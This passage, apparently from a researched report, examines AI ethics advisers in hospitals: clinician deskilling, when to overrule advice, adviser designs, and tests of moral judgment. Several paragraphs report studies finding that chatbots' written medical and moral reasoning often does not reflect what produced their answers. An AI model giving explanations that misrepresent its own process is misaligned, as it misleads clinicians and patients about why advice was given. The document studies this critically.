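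Some patients still need the old skill. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that trainees in gallbladder surgery can no longer acquire it in current programmes. It recommends that young surgeons who run into trouble call a more experienced colleague, which is possible only while such colleagues are still practising.

Hospitals could do something similar for ethics by keeping a few trained ethicists for the cases AI handles badly. But a surgeon usually knows when a laparoscopic operation is failing, because the patient is bleeding or the camera shows too little. There may be no such sign when ethical advice is bad, so clinicians need some skill to know when to call an ethicist.

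### Hospitals with little ethics support

AI advice is most useful to clinicians who have nobody else to ask. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* reports that 10% of the hospices and 14% of the outpatient teams surveyed had no access to ethics consultation.

In the United States, the problem is mostly that ethics services are little used and the people who provide them have little training. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* estimates that 97.1% of hospitals have an ethics programme. But *Survey: Ethics Consultations Gap Widening Between Small and Large Hospitals* (2021) reports that the median hospital handles only three consultations a year, the same as in 2000. On average, only 8% of the people who provide consultations have completed an advanced degree or fellowship in bioethics. Without a chatbot, clinicians in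 many hospitals would realistically have either a committee of colleagues with little training or no help at all. This is a good reason to let clinicians use AI advisers, even if the advisers are not as good as an experienced ethicist.

### The arguments made by 2022

Benzinger and colleagues searched for papers in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and analysed the reasons given in 44 of them. Arguments in favour of AI were that it might improve access for small hospitals, predict what incapacitated patients would want more accurately than relatives can, relieve relatives of some of the burden, reduce bias and improve clinicians' ethical competence.

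The critics replied that statistics about similar patients may not fit the individual, and that relatives might lose confidence if the software disagreed with them. Hospitals might also favour software whose predictions suited their budgets. One paper warned that clinicians who no longer worked through hard cases would develop less ethical sensitivity.

By 2022 scholars had argued both that AI would improve clinicians' moral skill and that AI would erode it. They had almost no evidence for either claim, since only one of the 44 papers was empirical. METHAD was the only system discussed that anyone had built, and nobody had used it on real patients. Few papers covered whether software could explain its advice, and hardly any covered how people would respond to it.

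Later work has mostly addressed those two questions, by testing chatbots' reasoning and running experiments on how advice changes people's minds. Much less of it has examined moral skill itself. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling still consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews.

### Somebody has to notice the question

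However good its advice, a chatbot can't help a doctor who doesn't see that there is anything to ask. The smallest US hospitals were more likely than others to name underuse as their ethics programme's greatest challenge, according to *Data on ethics programs fill knowledge gap*. Underuse included staff not identifying a need for the service.

Software might flag more ethical problems than busy staff notice, for example by picking out every feeding tube order for a patient with dementia and no advance directive. But in the case of the two daughters, the important fact is that the younger one disagrees, and that will be in the record only if somebody has asked her.

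Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, arguing that AI lacks moral sensitivity altogether and that larger datasets can't supply it. They argue this philosophically rather than from tests, and future systems may prove them wrong. Even if they do, clinicians' skill still matters, because flagging software depends on what staff have seen, asked about and written down. If staff notice less, the software will have less to work with.

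### Somebody has to catch bad advice

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that experts should defer to an AI only when they have no good reason to reject its answer in the case at hand. They therefore need to keep the ability to recognise such reasons, for example that the case is unlike those the AI was designed for.

The difficulty is that a clinician who checks an excellent adviser may do more harm than good. Suppose a case has two options, one of them right. Overruling the adviser improves decisions overall only if

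e × c > (1 – e) × f

where e is the share of advice that is wrong, c is the share of wrong advice that the clinician overrules, and f is the share of right advice that she overrules. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and she overrules 60% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 95 new ones. To break even, she could overrule only about 3% of the right advice. The better the adviser, the better the clinician has to be at telling good advice from bad.

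This is a serious objection to relying on clinicians as a safeguard, but it assumes that a clinician who doubts the advice will immediately do the opposite. She could instead phone an ethicist or check the facts again, in which case a false alarm takes up time but doesn't lead to a wrong decision. Clinicians can also catch some mistakes by paying attention to the case, even if their moral judgment is no better than the adviser's. For example, anyone who knows the patient could easily spot the mistake in advice to override the parents' refusal when the parents have in fact consented.

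A clinician is least likely to check advice that agrees with her. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others, who estimate that clinicians accept a false confirmation from AI in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. Showing the AI's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

### Families need reasons

Byrnes and Robinson (2025) argue that staff need to explain decisions to patients, relatives and colleagues, and that an AI ethics adviser that gives only a verdict does not equip them to do so.

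They illustrate this with a case that one of them handled as an ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay for something else. His refusal distressed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving medicine on a distressed patient, especially when a single dose is enough. But this patient would have needed forced doses twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The staff could then explain to his family why his case differed from cases in which force is justified.

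An adviser like METHAD might also have recommended respecting his refusal, with numbers showing that autonomy outweighed the medical benefit. Byrnes and Robinson compare that explanation to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. The staff would know that autonomy had outweighed the benefit, but not why.

Chatbots do give reasons. Byrnes and Robinson anticipate this reply and imagine using a language model to explain another program's verdict. They compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. He may find reasons that other doctors would give, but those reasons did not lead to his recommendation. Today's chatbots usually produce both the verdict and the reasons, so the comparison holds only if their reasons also play no part in producing their verdicts.

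### Whether the stated reasons produced the advice

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested this with commercial models and medical questions. One test removed steps from a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. Only a small fraction of the steps seemed necessary on their own, and removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. In another test, adding a hint towards a wrong answer substantially reduced accuracy, so something other than the medical facts could influence the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the evidence from removing steps is small in scale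 and limited to multiple-choice questions.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models often explained their correct answers to clinical questions less faithfully than their incorrect ones. A model may recognise a familiar pattern and then write a justification for the answer it has already reached. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer.

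Moral reasoning may be especially prone to this problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that models' appeals to universal ideals, the highest stage in Kohlberg's theory, may be a style they picked up in training rather than what drives their answers.

A chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its advice. This matters less to the family than it seems, because the doctor has to explain why a feeding tube would be wrong for their mother, not why the chatbot advised against it. She can use the chatbot's reasons if they are true, fit the patient and are strong enough to settle the matter. Unfaithful reasons matter more when she is deciding whether to trust the chatbot, because they can hide that its advice rests on a typical case of dementia or gives little weight to autonomy. She therefore has to judge the reasons on their merits.

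Clinicians also borrow reasons from guidelines and colleagues, and few people think this wrongs the patient. A doctor who reads a good explanation and puts it in her own words has done her duty, provided she understands it well enough to answer questions she did not put to the chatbot. The elder daughter may ask whether her mother is hungry, or why the hospital gave a feeding tube to the man in the next bed.

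A doctor could accept a recommendation that comes with good reasons without being moved by any of them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that moral advice influenced people whether or not an argument came with it.

### Whether staff may overrule the adviser

Byrnes and Robinson's second problem is how much authority the adviser should have. If staff are free to ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it is pointless. If they have to follow it, nobody can stop it when it is wrong, for instance if it recommended forcing the drugs on the 17-year-old because somebody had mistyped a value. Hospitals could employ ethicists to check the advice, but that would remove the saving that made the software attractive.

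Optional advice can be more useful than the first half of the dilemma implies. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' chest-pain trial were free to ignore GPT-4, but many changed their answers and improved. Nearly half of the military cadets changed their answers after hearing their adviser's first recommendation. Clinicians are also free to ignore human ethicists, but Byrnes and Robinson still think ethicists are useful because they give reasons that a clinician has to answer and learn details that no form would capture. A clinician can now argue with a chatbot and give it details too, but the chatbot still has only the information somebody has given it.

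Optional advice can also become hard to refuse. *When Medical AI Works Well*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín's 2026 essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that a doctor who disagrees with an AI may have to justify herself in a way that a doctor who agrees does not. After a bad outcome, a doctor who followed the AI shares responsibility with the hospital and the vendor, while one who rejected it may look reckless. *Why care resists coding* cites a related argument that clinicians may rely on AI to avoid legal liability rather than because they trust it.

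Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that clinicians have a duty to consult a tool that has proved more accurate, but no duty to defer to it. A doctor who departs from its recommendation should be able to say why it does not suit the patient, and hospitals should not penalise her for doing so. As with Vallor's soldiers, this safeguard works only while clinicians can still recognise bad advice.

### Answering for the decision

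*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* states the usual view that health professionals and their institutions remain responsible for patients' care whatever an AI recommends. Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that clinicians must therefore keep deliberating themselves. Otherwise they will take the blame for decisions they no longer really make.

Hospital staff already share responsibility for decisions, which are shaped by teams, specialists and protocols. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that staff can explain their part in a decision and be questioned about it, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct what an AI contributed. Evidence that an AI's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer supports their argument.

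But a doctor can be responsible for a decision without having worked it out herself. The family doctor who followed an ethicist's advice about a 15-year-old refusing a transfusion is responsible because she understood the advice, chose to follow it and could have refused. A doctor who copies a chatbot's verdict into the record without thinking is also responsible, and deserves blame for not thinking. Responsibility gives clinicians a reason to understand their decisions and to keep the power to refuse advice, but not to reach every decision unaided.

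*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises a different concern, which better advice can't remove. Some people think exercising a skill is valuable in itself, or as part of something else of value, such as caring for a patient. On this view, the elder daughter loses something if the doctor merely passes on a verdict, even a correct one. But she might benefit if the doctor spent the time saved sitting with her.

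### What clinicians could give up

Clinicians could stop memorising much of what they can look up, such as professional guidance and the legal order of priority among surrogates, if the AI cites sources they can check. They could let it draft the first list of considerations. They could also rely on it for minor questions with agreed answers, if they get enough practice elsewhere.

Even with good advice, clinicians would need to notice ethical problems, test the adviser's reasons against what they know of the patient, explain the decision and carry it out. In contested cases they would also need to weigh the options with the patient or family. An excellent adviser can describe the defensible options, but the best one may depend on what the patient cares about. If clinicians all took one model's answer, patients would hear about fewer choices.

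Clinicians may not be able to keep some of these skills if they lose others. A doctor may learn to recognise a weak argument against a feeding tube by making a few herself and hearing a nurse or the patient's daughter object. No study appears to have tested whether clinicians who stop working out their own answers can still tell when someone else's reasons are bad.

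## Which designs keep clinicians doing their own deliberating?

An AI ethics adviser could leave much of the deliberation to the clinician. It could withhold its advice until she has recorded her own view, ask her questions instead of giving answers, set out several defensible options, or help her prepare a meeting with the people involved. Hospitals could also have clinicians handle some cases without AI. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but mostly on diagnosis, treatment or tasks for the general public, so the case for using them in ethics rests largely on analogy.

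### Deciding before seeing the advice

The doctor types in the facts about the 78-year-old woman, and the adviser asks for her provisional judgment before it gives its own. She writes that she leans against tube feeding, mainly because of the distress it would cause, and that a clear statement by the patient in favour of it would change her mind. The adviser then shows its recommendation and reasons beside hers. If she changes her decision, she records why. This gives her practice in weighing the options and justifying a choice, but not in noticing the ethical problem, because she had already noticed it when she opened the program.

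Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, meaning one that interrupts quick, automatic judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the questions. One design made people answer first and let them revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button, and the third made everyone wait 30 seconds for it. The share of correct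 ingredients was:

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The figures also point to a cost in missed corrections. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time,

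success when the AI was right = (success on all questions – 0.25 × success when it was wrong) / 0.75

This gives roughly 72% for people who saw the advice at once and 67% for people with a forcing design. The forcing designs seem to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad, and the two effects cancelled out. If the same rates held for an adviser that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall success from about 69% to 65%. This is only a rough guide, because people might trust a better adviser more, but it suggests that forcing designs help decisions least when the advice is best.

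The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the diagnosis trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors gained from AI whether its opinion came first or second. The military cadets all answered alone before hearing any advice, and nearly half still changed their answer.

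Having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice is weak protection against bad advice. It may still preserve their skill, because a doctor who later defers to the AI has at least weighed the case once. That depends on her making a real attempt, which she may not do if she knows an answer will appear in a minute. The step would take a few minutes per case.

### Asking questions and giving no verdict

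Suppose the doctor types "Should we place the tube?" and the adviser asks what the patient said about illness, when, and to whom. When the doctor writes that the patient must not starve, it asks whether the patient seems hungry. It might also ask whether the doctor would lean the same way if only the younger daughter had visited. If the doctor asks for its opinion, it asks what she thinks instead. The doctor practises noticing what she has overlooked, as well as weighing the considerations and justifying her decision.

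The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an adviser of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). They named it after Socrates, who questioned people until they saw the weak points in their own beliefs. They objected to AI that makes moral decisions for people and to AI that works out what follows from a person's values, because in both cases the user does little of the reasoning. Their assistant would supply facts, clarify concepts and test the logic of an argument, and the user would draw the conclusion.

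In March 2026, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared a Socratic adviser with three others. They instructed five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play each of four roles:

- a Socratic questioner
- a "guardian angel" who comforts the user
- a rational counsellor who analyses costs, benefits and principles
- a "virtue exemplar" who mixes questions, sympathy and analysis

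Each model in each role discussed six dilemmas. In one, a physician must give a single organ to either a young unemployed patient with a history of alcohol abuse or an elderly philanthropist. In every conversation, the researcher described the dilemma, expressed hesitation or an objection, and then asked what the AI would choose in the user's place. The conversations produced 360 replies.

Coders rated the conversations from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and relationship building. Wu and colleagues then combined the average rating with a measure of balance:

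final score = average × (1 – standard deviation / average) = average – standard deviation

The standard deviation here measures how unevenly a role scored across the six qualities.

| Role | Average | Standard deviation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Socratic questioner | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |

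The Socratic questioner had the highest average score, but Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best all-round assistant, only because the questioner's scores were uneven. The questioner did best on autonomy, help with reasoning and neutrality, and worse on emotion. A frightened relative might need the more balanced virtue exemplar, but the questioner's strengths are the ones that matter for keeping a doctor deliberating.

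However, the scoring favoured the questioner on exactly those points. Replies got the top rating for help with reasoning if they used techniques such as Socratic questioning, and the top rating for neutrality if they handed the question back to the user. A model instructed to do both was bound to score well. The study also had no real advice-seekers, so it shows that models can play the role, but not that anyone reasons better after talking to them.

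Some indirect evidence comes from the fractions experiment. People who asked the AI for hints did about as well without it later as people who never had it, though they chose how to use the AI.

Having AI ask clinicians questions also fits a division of labour that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, defend in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that doctors must keep weighing the patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes.

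The main drawback of an AI adviser that asks questions is usability. A conversation takes longer than reading a paragraph, and a doctor who finds the questions irritating can get a verdict from an ordinary chatbot in seconds. Hospitals can't prevent this, so the adviser has to be useful enough that doctors choose it, for example by finding the relevant law during the conversation.

### Showing several defensible options

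Here, the adviser might offer the doctor three options: place the tube, feed the patient by hand for comfort, or try hand feeding for two weeks while the team treats her mouth infection and talks to both daughters. It gives the best case for each option and says what would have to be true of the patient for it to be right. It could also show how much physicians disagree, using panel data like ValuePrism's. The doctor chooses and explains her choice. She practises weighing the options and learns that colleagues disagree, but she doesn't practise thinking of the options herself.

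The panel figures could undermine the exercise, because a doctor who reads that 18 of 25 physicians would decide against the tube may adopt the majority's view without deliberating. The adviser should probably show the figures only after she has chosen. Hospitals would also need a panel's answers to cases similar to hers.

A large trial gives reason to doubt that a list of options makes clinicians think harder. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians were given up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, they chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already scored every combination, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose one with the top score.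 Each physician received one type of AI advice and handled one case without any.

| What physicians saw | Chose a top-scored treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, although only their lead over the "options to avoid" group was statistically significant. The researchers had expected the less directive formats to leave physicians more room to reason. The single recommendations were often poor, and the physicians who saw them improved on them, for instance by accepting the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and spent more time on the patient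 as a result. Several physicians who saw a list of options were frustrated that the AI suggested opposite treatments with similar confidence.

The result may not apply to ethical dilemmas. The sepsis options came with predicted risks but no arguments, so physicians had little to help them choose. In the feeding-tube case, each option would come with reasons, and the choice would depend partly on what the patient wanted, which the doctor can find out. The trial also tested physicians' decisions with AI, not their skill without it.

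The study by Sivaraman and colleagues weakens the assumption that a verdict always stops people thinking. A doctor who reads "do not place the tube" might change it to "no tube for now, and we meet again in two weeks", much as the physicians in the study adapted the advice they were given. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the user open the alternatives. But in a contested ethical case, a doctor in a hurry will probably never open them.

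### Preparing a conversation

The doctor could instead use the adviser to prepare for a family meeting. The adviser would list who should attend and which facts are missing, and draft questions for each daughter. During the meeting, a doctor or nurse would lead, and the adviser could keep a list of points nobody has covered, such as what hand feeding would involve. Afterwards it would draft a summary for the daughters to correct. If they still disagree and there is no advance directive, it would tell the doctor to call the hospital's ethicist.

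This design exercises skills that the others hardly use. The doctor has to listen to the daughters, explain her reasons to someone who may be angry, and carry out the decision. The staff and family weigh the decision together, so the nurse who has fed the patient every night contributes what she knows.

Support for this design comes mainly from staff's own reports after discussions led by people. In *Ethics Training Agents*, AI agents joined students' ethics discussions, but classroom discussions don't include grieving relatives, who may speak less freely if software is recording them.

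*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals define in advance when an AI agent must hand over to a human, for instance before a high-risk or irreversible step. It also suggests recording patients' wishes and values in a profile that combines advance directives with surveys. If the woman had completed one before her dementia advanced, the daughters might have had less to dispute. The paper recommends giving ethics committees training and tools to review the agents' decisions. These proposals are for autonomous agents, and the paper reports no trial of them.

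Meetings take more staff time than the other designs and, like ethics consultations, take time to arrange. The AI adviser saves preparation time but can't shorten a family disagreement, such as an argument between two sisters. A meeting would be excessive for a question about a patient's expensive gift.

### Handling some cases without AI

A hospital could also ask the doctor to handle every fourth dispute without AI. She would question the daughters, weigh the options and write down her decision and reasons. A colleague or ethicist would then review the case with her before anyone acted on her decision. She would practise every part of moral skill, including working out what to ask.

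In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests designing AI tools that sometimes test or coach the user instead of only producing answers. He points out that airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran have proposed that trainees regularly handle cases without AI. They compare this to US aviation guidance that pilots should periodically switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their article in *The Guardian*.

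The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that unaided work alone may not preserve skill. The doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without the software, so if the software caused the fall in their detection rate, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The review with a colleague may therefore matter more than the absence of AI, because the doctor learns what she missed. *Deskilling dilemma* similarly recommends feedback and reflection for moral skill, and practice sessions without digital aids for diagnostic skill.

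Under the one-in-four rule, a doctor who faces one or two ethical dilemmas a month would handle only three to six of them a year without AI. Teachers could add invented cases, though Vallor has doubts about simulations.

### What hospitals and teachers did in 2026

Most of the measures against skill loss that hospitals and medical schools discussed in 2026 concerned clinical reasoning rather than ethics. At the University of Missouri, a committee reworked the medical curriculum to include AI while preserving critical thinking, and students may have to work out which parts of a model's answer are accurate. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. AAMC reports that Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia has written guidance that students should think for themselves before checking AI.

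Supervisors also have a framework for trainees who use AI, called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement). Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes the framework, which comes from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. But some leaders were still asking which skills to protect. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked this at a conference in New York and said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there, Tanner reports.

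These measures are sensible, but the reports describe what people are doing and recommending, not what effect it has had. A hospital would also have to adapt them to protect moral skill. "Brain first, AI second" is easy to apply to a list of possible diagnoses, but in an ethical dispute, thinking first often means talking to the family before consulting the AI.

### Will busy staff click through?

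Any compulsory step encourages shortcuts. A doctor who has to enter a reason before seeing the AI's advice may type "discussed with family" every time. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a panel that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms", according to Becker's Health IT (2026). He concluded that hospitals can't keep relying on human checks for safety.

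The objection is strongest where the step comes up dozens of times a day, as it would for a pharmacist checking bottles. Ethical dilemmas are much rarer. If a doctor has two a month and the step adds ten minutes to each, it takes 20 minutes a month. The same step would be unbearable if software required it for every note and referral, so it can't protect clinicians' judgment in the small ethical choices they make all day.

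Hospitals can also make it useful for doctors to write down their provisional reasons. A doctor already has to justify a decision about a feeding tube in the patient's record, so the AI adviser could turn her provisional reasons into a draft of that note. A note that could apply to any patient would then look careless to the colleagues who read it. An ethicist could read a sample of the notes and discuss those that give little reasoning with the doctors who wrote them.

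Adding explanations to the advice is easier but seems to do less. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Explanations may not help with a decision about a feeding tube, because checking an argument about it takes about as much thought as making one.

### When holding back an answer could harm the patient

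If an AI adviser detects that a doctor is about to make a serious mistake but responds only with a question, the patient, who came for care, may be harmed for the sake of the doctor's learning.

The objection is decisive for questions of fact and law, and for cases where there is consensus. If the doctor is about to override parents who have in fact consented, or to ignore a valid advance directive, the adviser should tell her immediately. The argument for holding back a verdict applies only to contested cases, where there is no agreed answer. Even then, the adviser should volunteer any fact she seems to have missed.

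Contested cases are hard to tell from settled ones, because a model's answer seldom shows that a question is contested. An adviser could put each case to several models and treat disagreement as a sign that it is contested. Agreement would be less informative, because the models can all make the same mistake.

Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice mostly avoids the problem, since it delays the advice by only minutes, though some doctors will stick with a wrong first answer. Using an AI that never gives a verdict, or handling some cases without AI, carries more risk and requires a person who can step in. Surgical training already works this way, with trainees operating more slowly than their teachers while a teacher stands beside them.

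### Trainees and emergencies

Trainees have the most to gain from making the first attempt themselves. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that the first attempt is when a clinician begins to take ownership of a case, and that learners who skip it supervise outputs instead of building explanations. Besides never acquiring the reasoning skill, trainees may not learn when to trust an AI's output, and they may stop monitoring their own uncertainty (Cottingham, 2026). Recording a judgment with a confidence level, then comparing it with the AI's advice and a supervisor's view, would exercise all three abilities.

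Questions without a verdict also suit trainees, provided that a supervisor makes the final decision. Natali (2025) stresses that novices develop expertise through progressively harder cases under supervision. A trainee might start with consensus cases, where a supervisor can say that an answer is wrong, and move on to disputes like the two daughters'. Lists of options are better introduced later, because a trainee who always receives the list never learns to draw it up. Experienced doctors can use verdicts more freely. In *AI made me a better doctor*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, the physician Rachael Bedard writes that AI is improving her practice, but she worries about her students and residents.

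None of the slower designs suits an emergency. Suppose an unconscious man arrives bleeding heavily, and a friend says that he is a Jehovah's Witness. The doctor has no time for a Socratic conversation or a family meeting. She needs to be told directly to look for a valid written refusal of blood and to transfuse if there isn't one. The sepsis trial offers some support for giving a single recommendation, since its physicians typically decided in under two minutes and did best with that format. But *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under time pressure are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, which sometimes harms the patient, so the doctor may reject even a direct answer.

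Staff can deliberate before and after the emergency. Beforehand, they can rehearse such cases so that they know the rule and the reasons for it. The next day, the team can discuss what each of them would have done and why, before anyone reads the adviser's view.

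## How could one test whether clinicians' moral judgment is preserved?

Researchers could give some clinicians an AI ethics adviser for six months, test them without it, and compare them with colleagues who never had one. No published trial appears to have done this. The main difficulty is choosing the test, because the established tests of moral judgment each cover only some of what a clinician has to do. If the test couldn't detect a loss of skill, an adviser that caused one would look safe.

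### Tests of moral reasoning

The Defining Issues Test, which Hren and colleagues gave to medical students in Zagreb, asks people how much various considerations matter in a dilemma. The usual score, P, is the share of importance they give to ideals that everyone could accept, rather than to rules or personal interests. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such tests, describes both P and N2, a score from the revised version that also credits people for rating personal interests low. A few of the considerations are meaningless. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, researchers can exclude people who choose too many of these, since they may be trying to fake a good score.

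People's scores on the Defining Issues Test, a measure of moral reasoning, are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 between two occasions. But the scores also correlate with political attitudes, at 0.40 to 0.65. If an AI adviser persuaded a clinician to give rules more weight, her score could fall even though she reasoned as well as before.

The Moral Competence Test avoids some of this problem because people can score well whichever side they take. They rate arguments from –4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). Each argument belongs to one of six levels of moral quality, and the score is

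C = 100 × variation in the ratings explained by the arguments' moral level / total variation in the ratings

A person's C is 0 if she gives +3 to every argument on her own side and –3 to every argument on the other, and 100 if she gives the same rating to arguments of the same level, whichever side they support. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues, 2025) found an average C of 25.7 among 717 Czech students, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15.

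The Moral Competence Test has a particular weakness when used with clinicians, because one of its two dilemmas is about euthanasia. *The Teaching of Ethics and the Moral Competence* reports that people in Brazil and Mexico scored very low on this dilemma but about as well as Europeans on the other, which concerns workers who break into an office. About three quarters of the German students whom Nadolny and colleagues tested scored at least eight points apart on the two dilemmas. A firm view on euthanasia seems to make it harder to recognize good arguments for the opposing view, so the score may partly reflect the person's view on euthanasia.

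Both tests also supply the dilemma and a list of arguments, so a doctor could keep her score while forgetting how to think of the arguments herself.

### Tests of noticing

Researchers usually measure moral sensitivity by asking clinicians about themselves. *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of 11 instruments, most of them questionnaires. In the most common one, nurses rate how far they agree with 30 statements. None of the studies checked whether an instrument could detect change over time, which a trial of deskilling would require. Self-ratings may also miss deskilling, because a nurse who has stopped noticing ethical problems has no reason to rate herself lower.

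A more direct test is to give people a case and see which ethical issues they notice. *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* describes a 1989 Canadian study in which Philip Hébert gave medical students short cases containing seven to nine ethical issues and counted how many they listed. Naudé and Bornman (2026), in *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, analysed 120 South African students' written answers to 12 cases. Two raters agreed well on which answers met the standard, but the share of students who met it ranged from 35.5% to 95.5%, depending on the case. Students did better on cases that experts had rated as more morally intense. If a trial used different cases at each test without matching their difficulty, a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a change in skill.

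Asking people what ethical concerns they see in a case tells them that there are some. Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, tried to avoid this. They showed people an ambiguous hospital case, took it away, and asked them to pick the relevant statements from a list. The statements described values without naming them, and some concerned cost or reputation. Participants then divided points among their chosen statements by importance. Nurses recognised more of the issues related to the four principles of medical ethics than hospital managers did, and managers recognised more of the strategic ones. This suggests that the method measures real differences in what people notice, though the comparison involved only 48 people.

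### Conversations with simulated patients

Medical schools test practical skills at stations, where a student spends a few minutes with an actor playing a patient or relative. Singer, Cohen and colleagues (1993) designed ten-minute stations on ethics, described in *The ethics objective structured clinical examination*. At one station, a daughter asks the doctor to write a do-not-resuscitate order for her mother, who is competent and doesn't know about the request. Stations are the test closest to clinical work, because the doctor has to explain a decision to someone who may not like it.

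They are also very unreliable as a measure of one person's skill. *Performance-based assessment of clinical ethics using an objective structured clinical examination* (1996) reports a four-station test of 88 final-year students in Ontario. Its reliability was only 0.28, where 1 would mean that the scores contain no random error. A standard formula gives the number of stations needed for the usual target of 0.8:

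stations needed = 4 × (0.8 × (1 – 0.28)) / (0.28 × (1 – 0.8)) = about 41

That would take each student almost seven hours. Other skills are easier to test this way. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports a reliability of 0.82 for a general-medicine exam when standardised to ten stations, while ten stations like those in Ontario would reach about 0.49.

The marking was at most part of the problem. The average correlation between a student's scores at two stations was 0.07, so how well a student handled one ethical conversation barely predicted how well they handled another. Moral skill may depend heavily on the kind of case. A trial would therefore need many different cases, which it can cover by giving different clinicians different stations and comparing group averages.

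### How to score the cases
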